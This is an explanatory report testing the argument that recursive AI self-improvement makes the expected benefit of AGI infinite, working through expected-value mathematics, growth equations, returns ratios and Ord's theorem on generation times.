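# Does the prospect of unbounded AI growth make the expected benefit of artificial general intelligence infinite?

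## The argument and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Companies, governments and charities have to decide how much to spend on bringing about AGI or making it safe, and one common approach is to weigh the expected benefit against the cost. The benefit of AGI is hard to estimate because AI research is itself intellectual work, so an AGI could help build a better system, which could help build a better one still. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, and it is not obvious where it would stop. Some people conclude from this that the expected benefit of AGI is infinite, and that no finite price for it could be too high.

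Written out in full, the inference has five steps:

1. AGI can improve AI.
2. The improvement has no ceiling.
3. Benefit rises with capability, and it too rises without limit.
4. A positive probability of unlimited benefit makes the expected benefit infinite.
5. So any finite cost is worth paying.

These claims are of different kinds. Steps 1 and 2 concern engineering, physics and the economics of research. Step 3 is partly about economics and partly about what makes an outcome good, step 4 is mathematics, and step 5 is a rule for making choices. Evidence for one is therefore rarely evidence for the next. For example, an AI system might greatly speed up AI research, but the research might still reach a limit after modest gains.

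### Expected value and cost-effectiveness

Steps 4 and 5 depend on two technical terms. The *expected value* of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a health programme has a one in ten chance of saving 1,000 lives and a nine in ten chance of saving nobody. Its expected value is

0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100 lives.

The programme will never save exactly 100 people, because that figure is the average a funder could expect over many similar programmes. This is one reason people feel less sure of it when the gamble happens only once.

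A *cost-effectiveness ratio* divides the cost of an action by its expected benefit (some analysts give benefit per dollar instead). If the health programme costs $300,000, the ratio is $3,000 per expected life saved, which a funder can compare with another programme's ratio. The ratio should count only the difference the money makes, which may be much smaller than the total value at stake.

The last step of the argument follows from putting infinity into these definitions. An infinite benefit minus any finite cost, whether one dollar or a trillion, is still infinite, and the cost per unit of benefit is zero. Because this ratio is the same at every finite cost, it can't help anyone choose, even though zero looks like the best possible result for AGI.

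### Where the argument appears

The first two steps are based on a passage in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines; there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence ...", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The phrase now means any rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI.

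Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good only implies the repetition, in which one system creates a second, which creates a third, and so on. Modest versions of step 1 have already happened. Ord lists AI systems that found better methods for training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices and helped to write the code for new AI systems.

However, Good's passage does not contain step 2. "Far surpass" is a finite comparison, and a series of ever better machines can approach a fixed limit without reaching it, just as ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on keep rising but never reach 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, notes that many people have since questioned Good's "unquestionably". He describes three cases, all of which are compatible with step 1. In the weakest, which he calls a fizzle, each equal gain in performance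 requires exponentially more computing power, so that millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one. In the middle case, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In the strongest, a single system vastly improves itself in a short time.

A few years earlier, Good had described the benefit in large but finite terms. Good (1962) expected giant strides every month on many pressing problems, including those of medicine, once such machines existed. He thought a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much as one at the level of a small lizard, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more. The 1965 paper opens with a much stronger claim, that human survival depends on building the machine early. In its famous passage, Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided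 that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Shorter quotations tend to drop this condition, but a page from Santa Clara University preserves it.

Later writers on the subject also make conditional claims about very high stakes. In a single claim, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012, *Intelligence Explosion*) argue that a controlled intelligence explosion would benefit humanity "enormously", which is still a finite amount, and that an uncontrolled one could destroy everything we value. Yudkowsky holds that whether an AI's great power turns out well depends strictly on the AI's goals. Ord studies equations in which capability passes every finite level before a fixed date, but he is "not sure whether anyone working in this field believes this will actually happen" and expects something to stop the real process first.

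The full argument, including the step to infinity, does appear in Yarrow Bouchard's January 2026 post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing "grey goo" nanotech doom?* Bouchard asked how much the world should pay to speed up AGI development. The post is on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. "Friendly AI" is an older name for AGI that is safe and shares human aims, and "grey goo" is a catastrophe in which self-replicating nanobots kill everyone on Earth.

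The post starts from real arguments. In 1999 Yudkowsky gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of survival, expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and wanted greater-than-human intelligence to arrive first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was worth having early because it would help against other dangers. Both arguments compare one risk with another without relying on an infinite quantity, and a reader can dispute them on the evidence. For example, the war Yudkowsky expected had not happened by 2015.

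Bouchard then does some arithmetic. Take 10⁵² as the number of future lives that human extinction would prevent, a figure from a 2013 paper by Bostrom. Suppose that a rushed AI project has a chance of only 10⁻⁴⁰ of saving them. Then

10⁵² × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 10¹² expected lives,

or a trillion. At $3,000 a life, the post's figure from the charity evaluator GiveWell, the world should be willing to spend $3 quadrillion, which is many times what it produces in a year. The next move is to infinity. There is some probability that the number of future lives is infinite (here the post cites a newsletter essay of 2025, *Philanthropy With Infinite Stakes*), and "it doesn't matter how small" that probability is. So the world should spend an infinite amount.

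Bouchard does not endorse this. The post is a reductio ad absurdum, which follows the reasoning to a conclusion that nobody would accept. At the end, Bouchard claims at least a 1 in 10⁴⁸ chance of building friendly AI on $1 million a year, invites funders to ask for bank details, and puts the inconvenience of setting up a charity at "between a hundred and infinity human deaths". A reply in the comments opens with "Breaking character", followed by a complaint that people grade their own predictions too kindly.

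A 10⁻⁴⁸ chance of saving 10⁵² lives amounts to 10,000 expected lives, which are worth $30 million at the same price per life. Twenty years of the proposed budget would total $20 million, so the joke application succeeds under the rule that the post parodies. An application from anyone else willing to name a similar number would also succeed.

The finite and infinite calculations go wrong in different ways. The finite one depends on an exponent that nobody measured. If 10⁻⁴⁰ is changed to 10⁻⁵⁰, which is no easier to rule out, the justified spending falls from $3 quadrillion to $300,000. One commenter, who takes the risks of AI seriously, made the related complaint that an informal argument can seem more certain than it is because it contains mathematics. In the infinite calculation, the exponent makes no difference. Evidence about how likely success is can't change the conclusion as long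 as the chance is not zero. The post also offers a "1 in ∞" chance, which is not a positive probability, and an outcome with zero probability adds nothing to an expected value. The parody also goes further than step 5, which covers only finite costs, because an infinite benefit minus an infinite cost has no definite value.

None of these writers defends the literal claim that the expected benefit of AGI is infinite, and the post that spells it out is a parody. The five steps are best read as a reconstruction whose premises are held separately by different people and whose conclusion few would accept. Each step is still worth testing separately, because a reductio can show that an argument has gone wrong but not which step is at fault, and because some of the same steps support more modest arguments that people make in earnest.

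### Very large, unbounded, infinite, undefined

Much of the argument's pull comes from sliding between four descriptions of the benefit.

A *very large* benefit is finite, such as 10⁵² lives. Its expected value is small if its probability is small enough.

A benefit is *unbounded* if it has no highest possible level, even though every level anyone reaches is finite. The whole numbers are unbounded in this sense because there is no largest one, yet each is finite. Ord describes a path of AI progress with the same property, in which capability rises faster than any exponential and can always rise further, but is finite on every date.

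An *infinite expectation* is an expected value whose sum exceeds every finite number. It can arise when an infinitely good outcome has some positive probability, as in Pascal's wager on eternal life. It can also arise when every outcome has finite value, if the prizes grow fast enough to make up for their falling probabilities, as in the St Petersburg game.

An *undefined expectation* is an expected value that has no answer, finite or infinite. This happens when the possible gains and the possible losses both add up to infinity, or when the total depends on the order in which you add the terms.

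The second description does not guarantee the third, although step 4 assumes it does. A short calculation shows this for a lottery that pays *n* with probability 1/2ⁿ, so that a prize of 1 has probability one half, a prize of 2 one quarter, a prize of 3 one eighth, and so on without end. The probabilities add up to 1, and there is no highest prize. Let *S* be the expected value.

*S* = 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …

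*S*/2 = 1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + …

*S* − *S*/2 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1, so *S* = 2.

The second line is the first with every term halved, and the third subtracts the second from the first by combining like terms. A ticket in this lottery therefore has an expected value of 2, even though the prizes have no upper limit. There is a positive chance of winning more than 100, or even more than a trillion, but these chances shrink much faster than the prizes grow.

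The phrase "a positive probability of unlimited benefit" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that for every finite level of benefit, there is some chance of exceeding it. That is true of this lottery, and its expectation is 2. Or it may mean that there is some chance of an infinite benefit, in which case the expectation is also infinite, provided there is no chance of an infinite loss. The claim that AI could improve without limit supports at most the first reading. To get from that reading to an infinite expectation, a defender of step 4 would have to show how fast the probabilities of very high benefits fall off, which is much harder to know than that no ceiling exists.

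Small changes to the lottery produce the other cases.

| Description | Possible outcomes and their probabilities | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 10⁵² with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, otherwise nothing | 10¹² |
| Unbounded, finite expectation | *n* with probability 1/2ⁿ | 2 |
| Infinite expectation | 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ | 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which passes every finite number |
| Undefined expectation | a gain of 2ⁿ when *n* is odd, a loss of 2ⁿ when *n* is even, each with probability 1/2ⁿ | 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which has no answer |

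In the last row, the result depends on the order in which the terms are added. Adding two gains for every loss makes the running total rise without limit, and reversing that ratio makes it fall without limit. This row matters for AGI because of the conditions that Good, Yudkowsky, and Muehlhauser and Salamon attach to their claims. If the same technology could bring unlimited good or unlimited harm, anyone who argues that the benefits sum to infinity has to explain why the harms do not.

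The next four sections test steps 1 and 2. They cover, in order, the equations under which AI that improves AI could grow without limit, the time each round of improvement needs, the measured strength of the feedback, and the physical limits on computation and resources. The report then tests step 3 by examining how much good extra capability and wealth do. Two sections then cover what follows when an expected value is infinite or undefined (step 4) and the rules people have proposed for choosing in such cases (step 5). Finally, the report tests step 5 in practice by examining what a cost-effectiveness estimate of work on AI can show when every number in it is finite.

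## How AI that improves AI could grow without limit

Researchers who study step 2, the claim that improvement has no ceiling, usually start from a differential equation. Such an equation gives the speed of improvement at any moment in terms of the level AI has already reached. The most common one is

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A measures how capable or efficient AI is, and dA/dt is the rate at which A is rising. The constant k sets the overall pace. The power r, called the *growth exponent*, determines how much improvements in AI speed up further progress. Doubling A multiplies the rate of progress by 2^r, so the rate doubles when r = 1, more than doubles when r is above 1, and less than doubles when r is below 1.

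### Solving the equation

Suppose that A starts at 1. Dividing both sides by A^r and adding up the changes since the start gives, for any r other than 1,

A^(1−r) = 1 + (1 − r)kt

A = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1−r))

When r = 1, the solution is the ordinary exponential, A = e^(kt).

If r is between 0 and 1, the quantity in square brackets rises steadily and A grows as a power of time, which is slower than an exponential. If r is above 1, the quantity in brackets falls to zero at time t* = 1/(k(r − 1)). The exponent outside the brackets is negative in this case, so A rises as the quantity falls and passes every finite level before t*, which is called a *finite-time singularity*.

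With k = 0.5 a year, the equation gives these values of A:

| Growth exponent r | Time to first doubling | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.49 years | 7.6 | 25 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.39 years | 12 | 90 | 148 |
| 1.2 | 1.29 years | 32 | 100,000 | infinite |

The curves are hard to tell apart at first because the fastest first doubling takes only ten weeks less than the slowest. After that, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last when r = 0.8, and about 13% less time when r = 1.2. In the second case, the doubling times add up to exactly ten years, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 1, so infinitely many doublings fit into a decade.

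The result doesn't depend on progress following the curve exactly. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove that if progress is always at least as fast as kA^r, with r above 1, A reaches infinity no later than the date the formula gives. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that lowering the exponent towards 1 only postpones the singularity, which disappears when the exponent is exactly 1. In the example above, the singularity comes after 100 years with an exponent of 1.02 and after 2,000 years with an exponent of 1.001.

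All three curves in the table grow without bound. Even on the slowest, with r = 0.8, A reaches a million after about 148 years and continues to rise. Ord notes that diminishing returns in standard models of this kind work the same way at every scale, so they can slow growth but never stop it. The power-law equation therefore can't be evidence that AI has no ceiling, because anyone who uses it has already assumed there is none. The value of r determines whether A reaches infinity by a fixed date.

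### Where the exponent comes from

To work out what r might be, modellers need an account of how research produces improvements. Several of them borrow one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's version, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. Economists call the theory *semi-endogenous growth* because growth comes from research inside the economy but can't continue at a steady rate unless the number of researchers keeps growing.

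The power λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ = 0.6, doubling the staff speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5. The power β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β = 0.4, each doubling of A lowers the percentage growth rate that the same staff produce by about a quarter. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

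With a fixed number of human researchers, A grows only as a power of time, and its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. AI changes this because better AI adds to the research staff. Suppose that AI does all the research, C is the computing power available, and A is now AI's efficiency, meaning the amount of research labour that each unit of computing power supplies. Then L = CA, and

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

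If C stays constant, this is the power-law equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. The λ is there because better AI means more researchers, and the −β because the remaining ideas are harder. A singularity follows if λ is greater than β.

Many authors report a different number, the *returns ratio* λ/β. Dividing Jones's equation by A gives the growth rate of A, which is δL^λ A^(−β). Doubling the research labour multiplies this growth rate by 2^λ. The growth rate returns to its old value once A^β has also risen by a factor of 2^λ, which takes λ/β doublings of A. One doubling of research labour therefore produces λ/β doublings of efficiency before progress slows to its former pace. If the ratio is above 1, the gain in efficiency is more than enough to supply the next doubling of research labour.

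The growth exponent and the returns ratio have a simple relationship:

r − 1 = λ − β = β(λ/β − 1)

Since β is positive, the two numbers are always on the same side of 1, but they are otherwise different.

| λ | β | Growth exponent, 1 + λ − β | Returns ratio, λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 3 |

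The returns ratio and the growth exponent are easy to confuse because some authors use r for one and some for the other. If β = 0.5, a returns ratio of 1.2 corresponds to a growth exponent of 1.1. In the worked example, mistaking the returns ratio for the growth exponent would move the singularity from year 20 to year 10.

The returns ratio is popular because researchers can estimate it from past data. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the conventional method compares how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the research inputs behind them have grown. If the algorithms improved faster, the ratio is above 1.

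This threshold applies when better software is the only thing that feeds back into research, and other feedback loops can lower it. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) models an economy in which extra output also pays for more machines and more AI workers. In this model, a singularity occurs if the returns ratio plus the exponent on capital (the power to which the stock of machines is raised in calculating output) exceeds 1. The paper takes a returns ratio of 0.32 from research on productivity in the whole US economy. That ratio is far too low to produce a singularity by itself, but a capital exponent above 0.68 would make up the difference.

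*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with a second one, in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. In the paper's simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. This is evidence that the combined loops could be strong, but the timing depends on the equations still holding at levels of technology far beyond the data.

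### Faster than any exponential, but never infinite

The power law is a convenient choice, and Ord asks what happens without it. Let dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. Climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

A reaches infinity at t* if this integral converges, meaning that its value is finite, and never reaches infinity if it diverges. Ord calls convergence the *blow-up condition*. For f(A) = 0.5A^1.2 and a starting value of 1, the integral is 10, which matches the table.

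Under the power law, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity, but Ord uses the equation dA/dt = A log A to show that this is not true in general. The integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but has no upper limit, so A is finite on every date even though it outgrows every exponential. This growth is a *double exponential*, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

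Ord also suggests how such an equation could arise. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one contributes in proportion to log A because researchers learn a little from one another, then their total contribution is proportional to A log A.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had come to a similar equation earlier, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He based it on the value of networks. If the internet doubles in size, he argued, its value to each user rises but doesn't double, so he made the value per user proportional to the logarithm of the number of users. He preferred this to a power above 1 because he thought the historical data matched a double exponential, and because he found it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge, given apparently finite resources of matter and energy".

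Neither reason is strong. Kurzweil's historical evidence was that computing power per dollar had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the time he wrote. Many different curves fit growth that speeds up in this way. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. It follows a path of roughly e^(0.05t²), which is faster than any exponential, slower than a double exponential, and has no singularity. If finite matter and energy rule out infinite knowledge, they also rule out knowledge that eventually passes every finite level, as it would under Kurzweil's equation if growth continued forever.

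A curve with a singularity can also be lower than one without at almost every date before the singularity. Moravec's version of the equation, dA/dt = kA(1 + log A), never reaches infinity in finite time. If it starts from A = 1 with k = 0.5, like the curves in the table, A is about 72,000 after five years, when the singular curve with r = 1.2 has reached only 32. After ten years it is about 10⁶⁴. The singular curve overtakes it less than a ten-thousandth of a second before the end of the tenth year. Moravec's equation therefore implies far more capable AI in year nine.

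Very similar equations can also produce the two different kinds of growth. Replacing A log A with A(log A)² is enough to produce a singularity. Ord thinks that in continuous equations the zone between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and that a small amount of duplicated research or a slight shortage of ideas could push AI progress out of it. He also notes that the blow-up condition depends on f at every level up to infinity. Measurements over a limited range can make a singularity more or less plausible, but they can't show whether one would occur without an assumption about the shape of the whole curve.

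### More AI workers and a wider range of work

In the derivation from Jones's equation, better AI only increases the research labour that the same computers supply. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion and notes that there is still no model of rising intelligence. Tadepalli objects to a related assumption, that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. If that were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

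Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. *Efficiency* is the output AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do, so raising it is like hiring more AI workers. *Capability* is the share of tasks AI can do at all, so raising it lets those workers do more kinds of work. The terms differ slightly from ordinary usage, because doing the same task better counts as efficiency.

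A 1% rise in the level of AI technology, A, raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. The tasks depend on one another, and a number σ between 0 and 1 measures how easily more work on one can make up for less on another. With computing power and human staff held fixed, a singularity requires both

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

The efficiency inequality is the earlier condition, λ > β, with η included, but the capability inequality is new. If only humans can do a share h of the tasks, total research output can never exceed L/h^(1/(1−σ)), where L is now the human staff. With σ = 0.5 and a tenth of the tasks left to humans, this limit is 100 times what the humans would produce without AI, however cheap AI becomes. Research can therefore keep accelerating only if the share of tasks left to humans keeps shrinking fast enough.

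With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the growth exponent in the simpler model was 1.2. If η = 1 and σ = 0.5, a singularity requires μ to be above one third, so each time A doubles, AI must take over more than a fifth of the tasks that humans still do. If μ is only 0.2, the long-run growth exponent falls to 0.84 and there is no singularity.

Greater capability alone can't produce unlimited growth either. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computing power must be spread over more tasks, and the number of AI workers stays the same. An AI company could automate nearly every research task and still see its progress slow.

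Tadepalli then estimates a returns ratio for each kind of progress, both of which must be above 1 for an explosion. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, but both have wide ranges that extend below 1. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both ratios were above 1 in 49% of the draws. The efficiency ratio was above 1 in 56% and the capability ratio in 85%, so testing either one alone would make an explosion look more likely. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are poor and the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

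The capability figure also depends on an extrapolation. There is no complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The calculation assumes that every doubling of this length lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to humans. For a singularity, that has to remain true however little work is left, even if some of the remaining tasks are hard for reasons other than their length. The data cover tasks of limited length, and they can't show whether AI would remain unable to do some small set of tasks.

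### Yudkowsky's case for strong returns

Yudkowsky considered the same feedback in 2013 without settling on an equation. He called the key quantity the *returns on cognitive reinvestment*. An AI or its developers can put computing power and better algorithms into intellectual work, which can produce larger, faster or better-designed minds. The question is whether each round of investment yields enough to sustain the next.

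Yudkowsky compares AI self-improvement to the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction levelled off while each neutron led, on average, to slightly less than one new neutron. Fermi's team then raised the average to 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until they shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. The returns ratio has the same kind of threshold at 1. Yudkowsky adds that the analogy is limited because a capable AI, unlike uranium, might look for ways around an obstacle.

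In the fizzle, his weakest case, the gain from an amount of work w is only the natural logarithm of w. With w = 1,000, the first gain is 6.908. Adding that gain to the work and recalculating gives 6.915, and further rounds don't change the third decimal place. AI does improve AI here, but the gains converge to a limit. No power-law equation with a positive k behaves like this, which is another sign that the power law leaves out some possibilities.

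Yudkowsky argues for much stronger returns, starting with evidence from human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he infers that large gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more evolutionary effort. He also points out that people have never been able to use the profits from agriculture, science or computers to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the equivalent investments in itself, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than human growth has been.

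The argument about evolution is a reason to think that β in Jones's equation is small, at least up to the human level. This evidence is indirect, because natural selection and deliberate research are very different processes, and Yudkowsky calls his short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It also covers only a small range of intelligence, while the blow-up condition applies to every level above that range. The argument about self-investment is stronger, because it identifies a feedback loop that was absent from human history. But that loop may still be weak, and Yudkowsky treats the size of the returns as an open problem and doesn't expect precise calculations of it.

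### What the modellers believe about the infinity

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite, and compares the singularities in these models with those in physics, which physicists often take as a sign that a model must fail somewhere before that point. A curve with a singularity can still be useful if it predicts part of the path better than an exponential would.

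A small change to the exponential equation shows how a model can fit well and then fail:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

In this equation, A levels off at K. If K is a billion and A has reached 1,000, the extra term lowers the growth rate by one part in a million. Nobody could detect that difference, so the data would look exponential and could not be used to estimate the ceiling. Ord expects that singular growth could likewise fit AI progress closely over a huge range of capability, even if that progress eventually plateaus.

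Other modellers avoid the infinity in different ways. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year, a high but finite rate, and warn that predicting it means using economic models outside the conditions in which they have been tested. Jafari and colleagues define a singularity as capability reaching infinity in finite time, but they aim partly to show how limits on power, cooling and memory could rule it out. Even Kurzweil, who did more than most to popularise the word, writes in the epilogue of *The Singularity Is Near* that the Singularity he describes does not reach infinite levels of computation or memory.

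Some measures of AI could go to infinity without anything strange happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If a system's error rate on some kind of task falls to zero on a certain date, this average passes every finite number by that date. A graph of it would look like a completed singularity, although accuracy has only risen to 100%. Users gain a finite benefit from eliminating the remaining mistakes, and the system may still be unable to do many other kinds of work.

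## Why each round of improvement must keep getting shorter

In the continuous equations, even the smallest gain in capability immediately speeds up research. In practice, developers must design, train and test an AI system before it can help them build the next one, so the feedback comes in rounds. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He argues that the generation time, more than the size of each gain, determines whether capability could become infinite by a fixed date.

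Audio feedback also comes in rounds. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps that each last about that long. A continuous equation describes this well enough because the steps are short. A round of AI development can take months or years, so an equation for AI growth has to include the delay.

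### Rounds of a fixed length

Suppose that every round takes one year. Let Aₙ be capability after *n* rounds, and let the gain in each round depend on the level already reached:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the continuous version, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after exactly one year. In yearly rounds, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and has 209 digits after ten years. But A is still finite at every date, because only finitely many yearly rounds fit before it and each one adds a finite amount. The same is true for any f that gives a finite gain at every finite level.

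In the continuous equations, growth was faster than exponential without reaching infinity in only a narrow range of cases. When rounds have a fixed length, growth that is faster than exponential never reaches infinity. Ord gets the same result from a continuous equation in which the current rate of progress depends on the level of AI a fixed time earlier. The delay therefore prevents the infinity, whether or not capability increases in sudden jumps.

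### The singularity theorem

Rounds need not have a fixed length, because better AI might also finish each round sooner. Let Tₙ be the time that round *n* takes and ΔAₙ the gain it brings. Ord's theorem is that A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite number.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows to infinity.

He calls the condition on the times the *Zeno condition*, because it allows infinitely many steps in a finite time, as in Zeno's paradoxes of motion. The condition on the gains is the *boundlessness condition*.

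If the rounds' times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and their gains have a finite sum. If the gains of all the rounds add up to a finite number, A stays below a fixed limit even after infinitely many rounds. So A can grow without bound by a fixed date only if the times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one. When both conditions hold, for every finite level there is a round that takes A past it, and all the rounds finish within a finite time.

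It is not enough for the generation time to shrink towards zero. If round *n* takes 1/*n* years, the total time is

1 + ½ + (⅓ + ¼) + (⅕ + ⅙ + ⅐ + ⅛) + …

Each bracket adds up to more than ½, and there are infinitely many brackets, so the total grows without limit. If round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years instead, the rounds shorten slightly faster and the total is about 100.6 years.

Ord contrasts two examples that use these sequences. In the first, round *n* takes 1/*n* years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all within 25 months, but it never becomes infinite. In the second, round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to A. A gains only about 516 in the first century, then becomes infinite seven months later. The gains don't have to grow for A to become infinite, but the rounds must shorten fast enough, however large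 the gains are.

The length of each round depends partly on luck. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) analyses a model in which improvements of a fixed percentage arrive at random times. If the average waiting times add up to a finite number, A reaches infinity in finite time with probability 1, and otherwise the probability is 0. In this model, a run of quick discoveries can therefore make a singularity happen sooner, but it can't cause one if the average waiting times add up to infinity.

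### Solomonoff's doublings, with and without a floor

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the simplest process that meets both conditions in 1985. Computer speeds had long been doubling at regular intervals, a trend known as Moore's law. Solomonoff supposed that AI researchers take over the work of keeping it going. Each doubling of computer speed then makes the researchers themselves twice as fast, so they need half as long for the next doubling. If the first takes two years, the total time is

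2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and by then the computers are infinitely fast.

Moravec later showed that the total time can stay finite even if speeds rise more slowly than exponentially. If the machines of generation *n* are *n*² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2, 2/4, 2/9, 2/16 years and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. Machines only *n* times as fast would not be enough, because their rounds shrink in proportion to 1/*n* and the total time grows without limit.

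Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but now it takes a month, and so does every later doubling.

| Time since the start | Speed if rounds keep halving | Speed if no round is shorter than a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 | 16 |
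| 4 years | infinite | 64 |
| 5 years | – | 262,144 |
| 6 years | – | about 1.1 billion |

The two processes are identical for most of the four years, so no one could tell from a record of their progress which was under way. By year 4, the process with a floor has completed six doublings. After that it grows exponentially, doubling twelve times a year, which is a factor of 4,096 each year.

A minimum round length can keep speed from becoming infinite without making progress slow. If the shortest possible round were a day, speed would rise 2,048-fold by year 4 and then double every day.

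A minimum length for each round does not limit how far improvement can go. A process that doubles every month will eventually pass any finite level if nothing else stops it. Ord's theorem is therefore compatible with limitless growth over unlimited time, and with step 2 of the argument, which is only that improvement has no ceiling. The theorem makes it hard to reach infinity by a fixed date. Growth at the slower pace can produce an infinite total only if it continues forever.

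Falling doubling times are weak evidence of a singularity for the same reason. If every round takes a year and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, the average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5. It halves each round, as in Solomonoff's process, but capability never reaches infinity in finite time because each round still takes a full year. Solomonoff's process does reach infinity, because its doubling time halves after every doubling. Ord therefore wants researchers to track the generation time, meaning how long each round takes, and suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report it.

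### How short a round could become

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. AI can improve AI in many ways, some much slower than others. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the most advanced chips, would take decades, while designing a better way to train a large model takes months. AI might cut each of these times by a large factor, but Ord expects every kind of improvement to need some minimum time. Forethought, a research organisation, ranks the main feedback loops similarly. Software has the shortest delays because it requires only training new models, and chip production has the longest because it requires new factories.

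Recent training runs give a rough idea of the present pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises a November 2026 investigation of the AI company Anthropic by the research organisation METR. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October. These gaps of a month or two are not necessarily generation times, because a company can train several models at once and its researchers need time to use a new model before it affects the design of a later one.

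One objection is that some improvement loops already run at machine speed. For example, an AI agent can take only seconds to redesign its own *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. Perhaps a loop like this could drive an explosion while the slower ones lag behind.

Ord replies that the fast loops cover only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research. An unchanged model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold may find some improvements, but he expects it to run out of them quickly. Such a loop would fail the theorem's boundlessness condition. A constant generation time of one second would also fail the Zeno condition, because only about 32 million generations would fit in a year.

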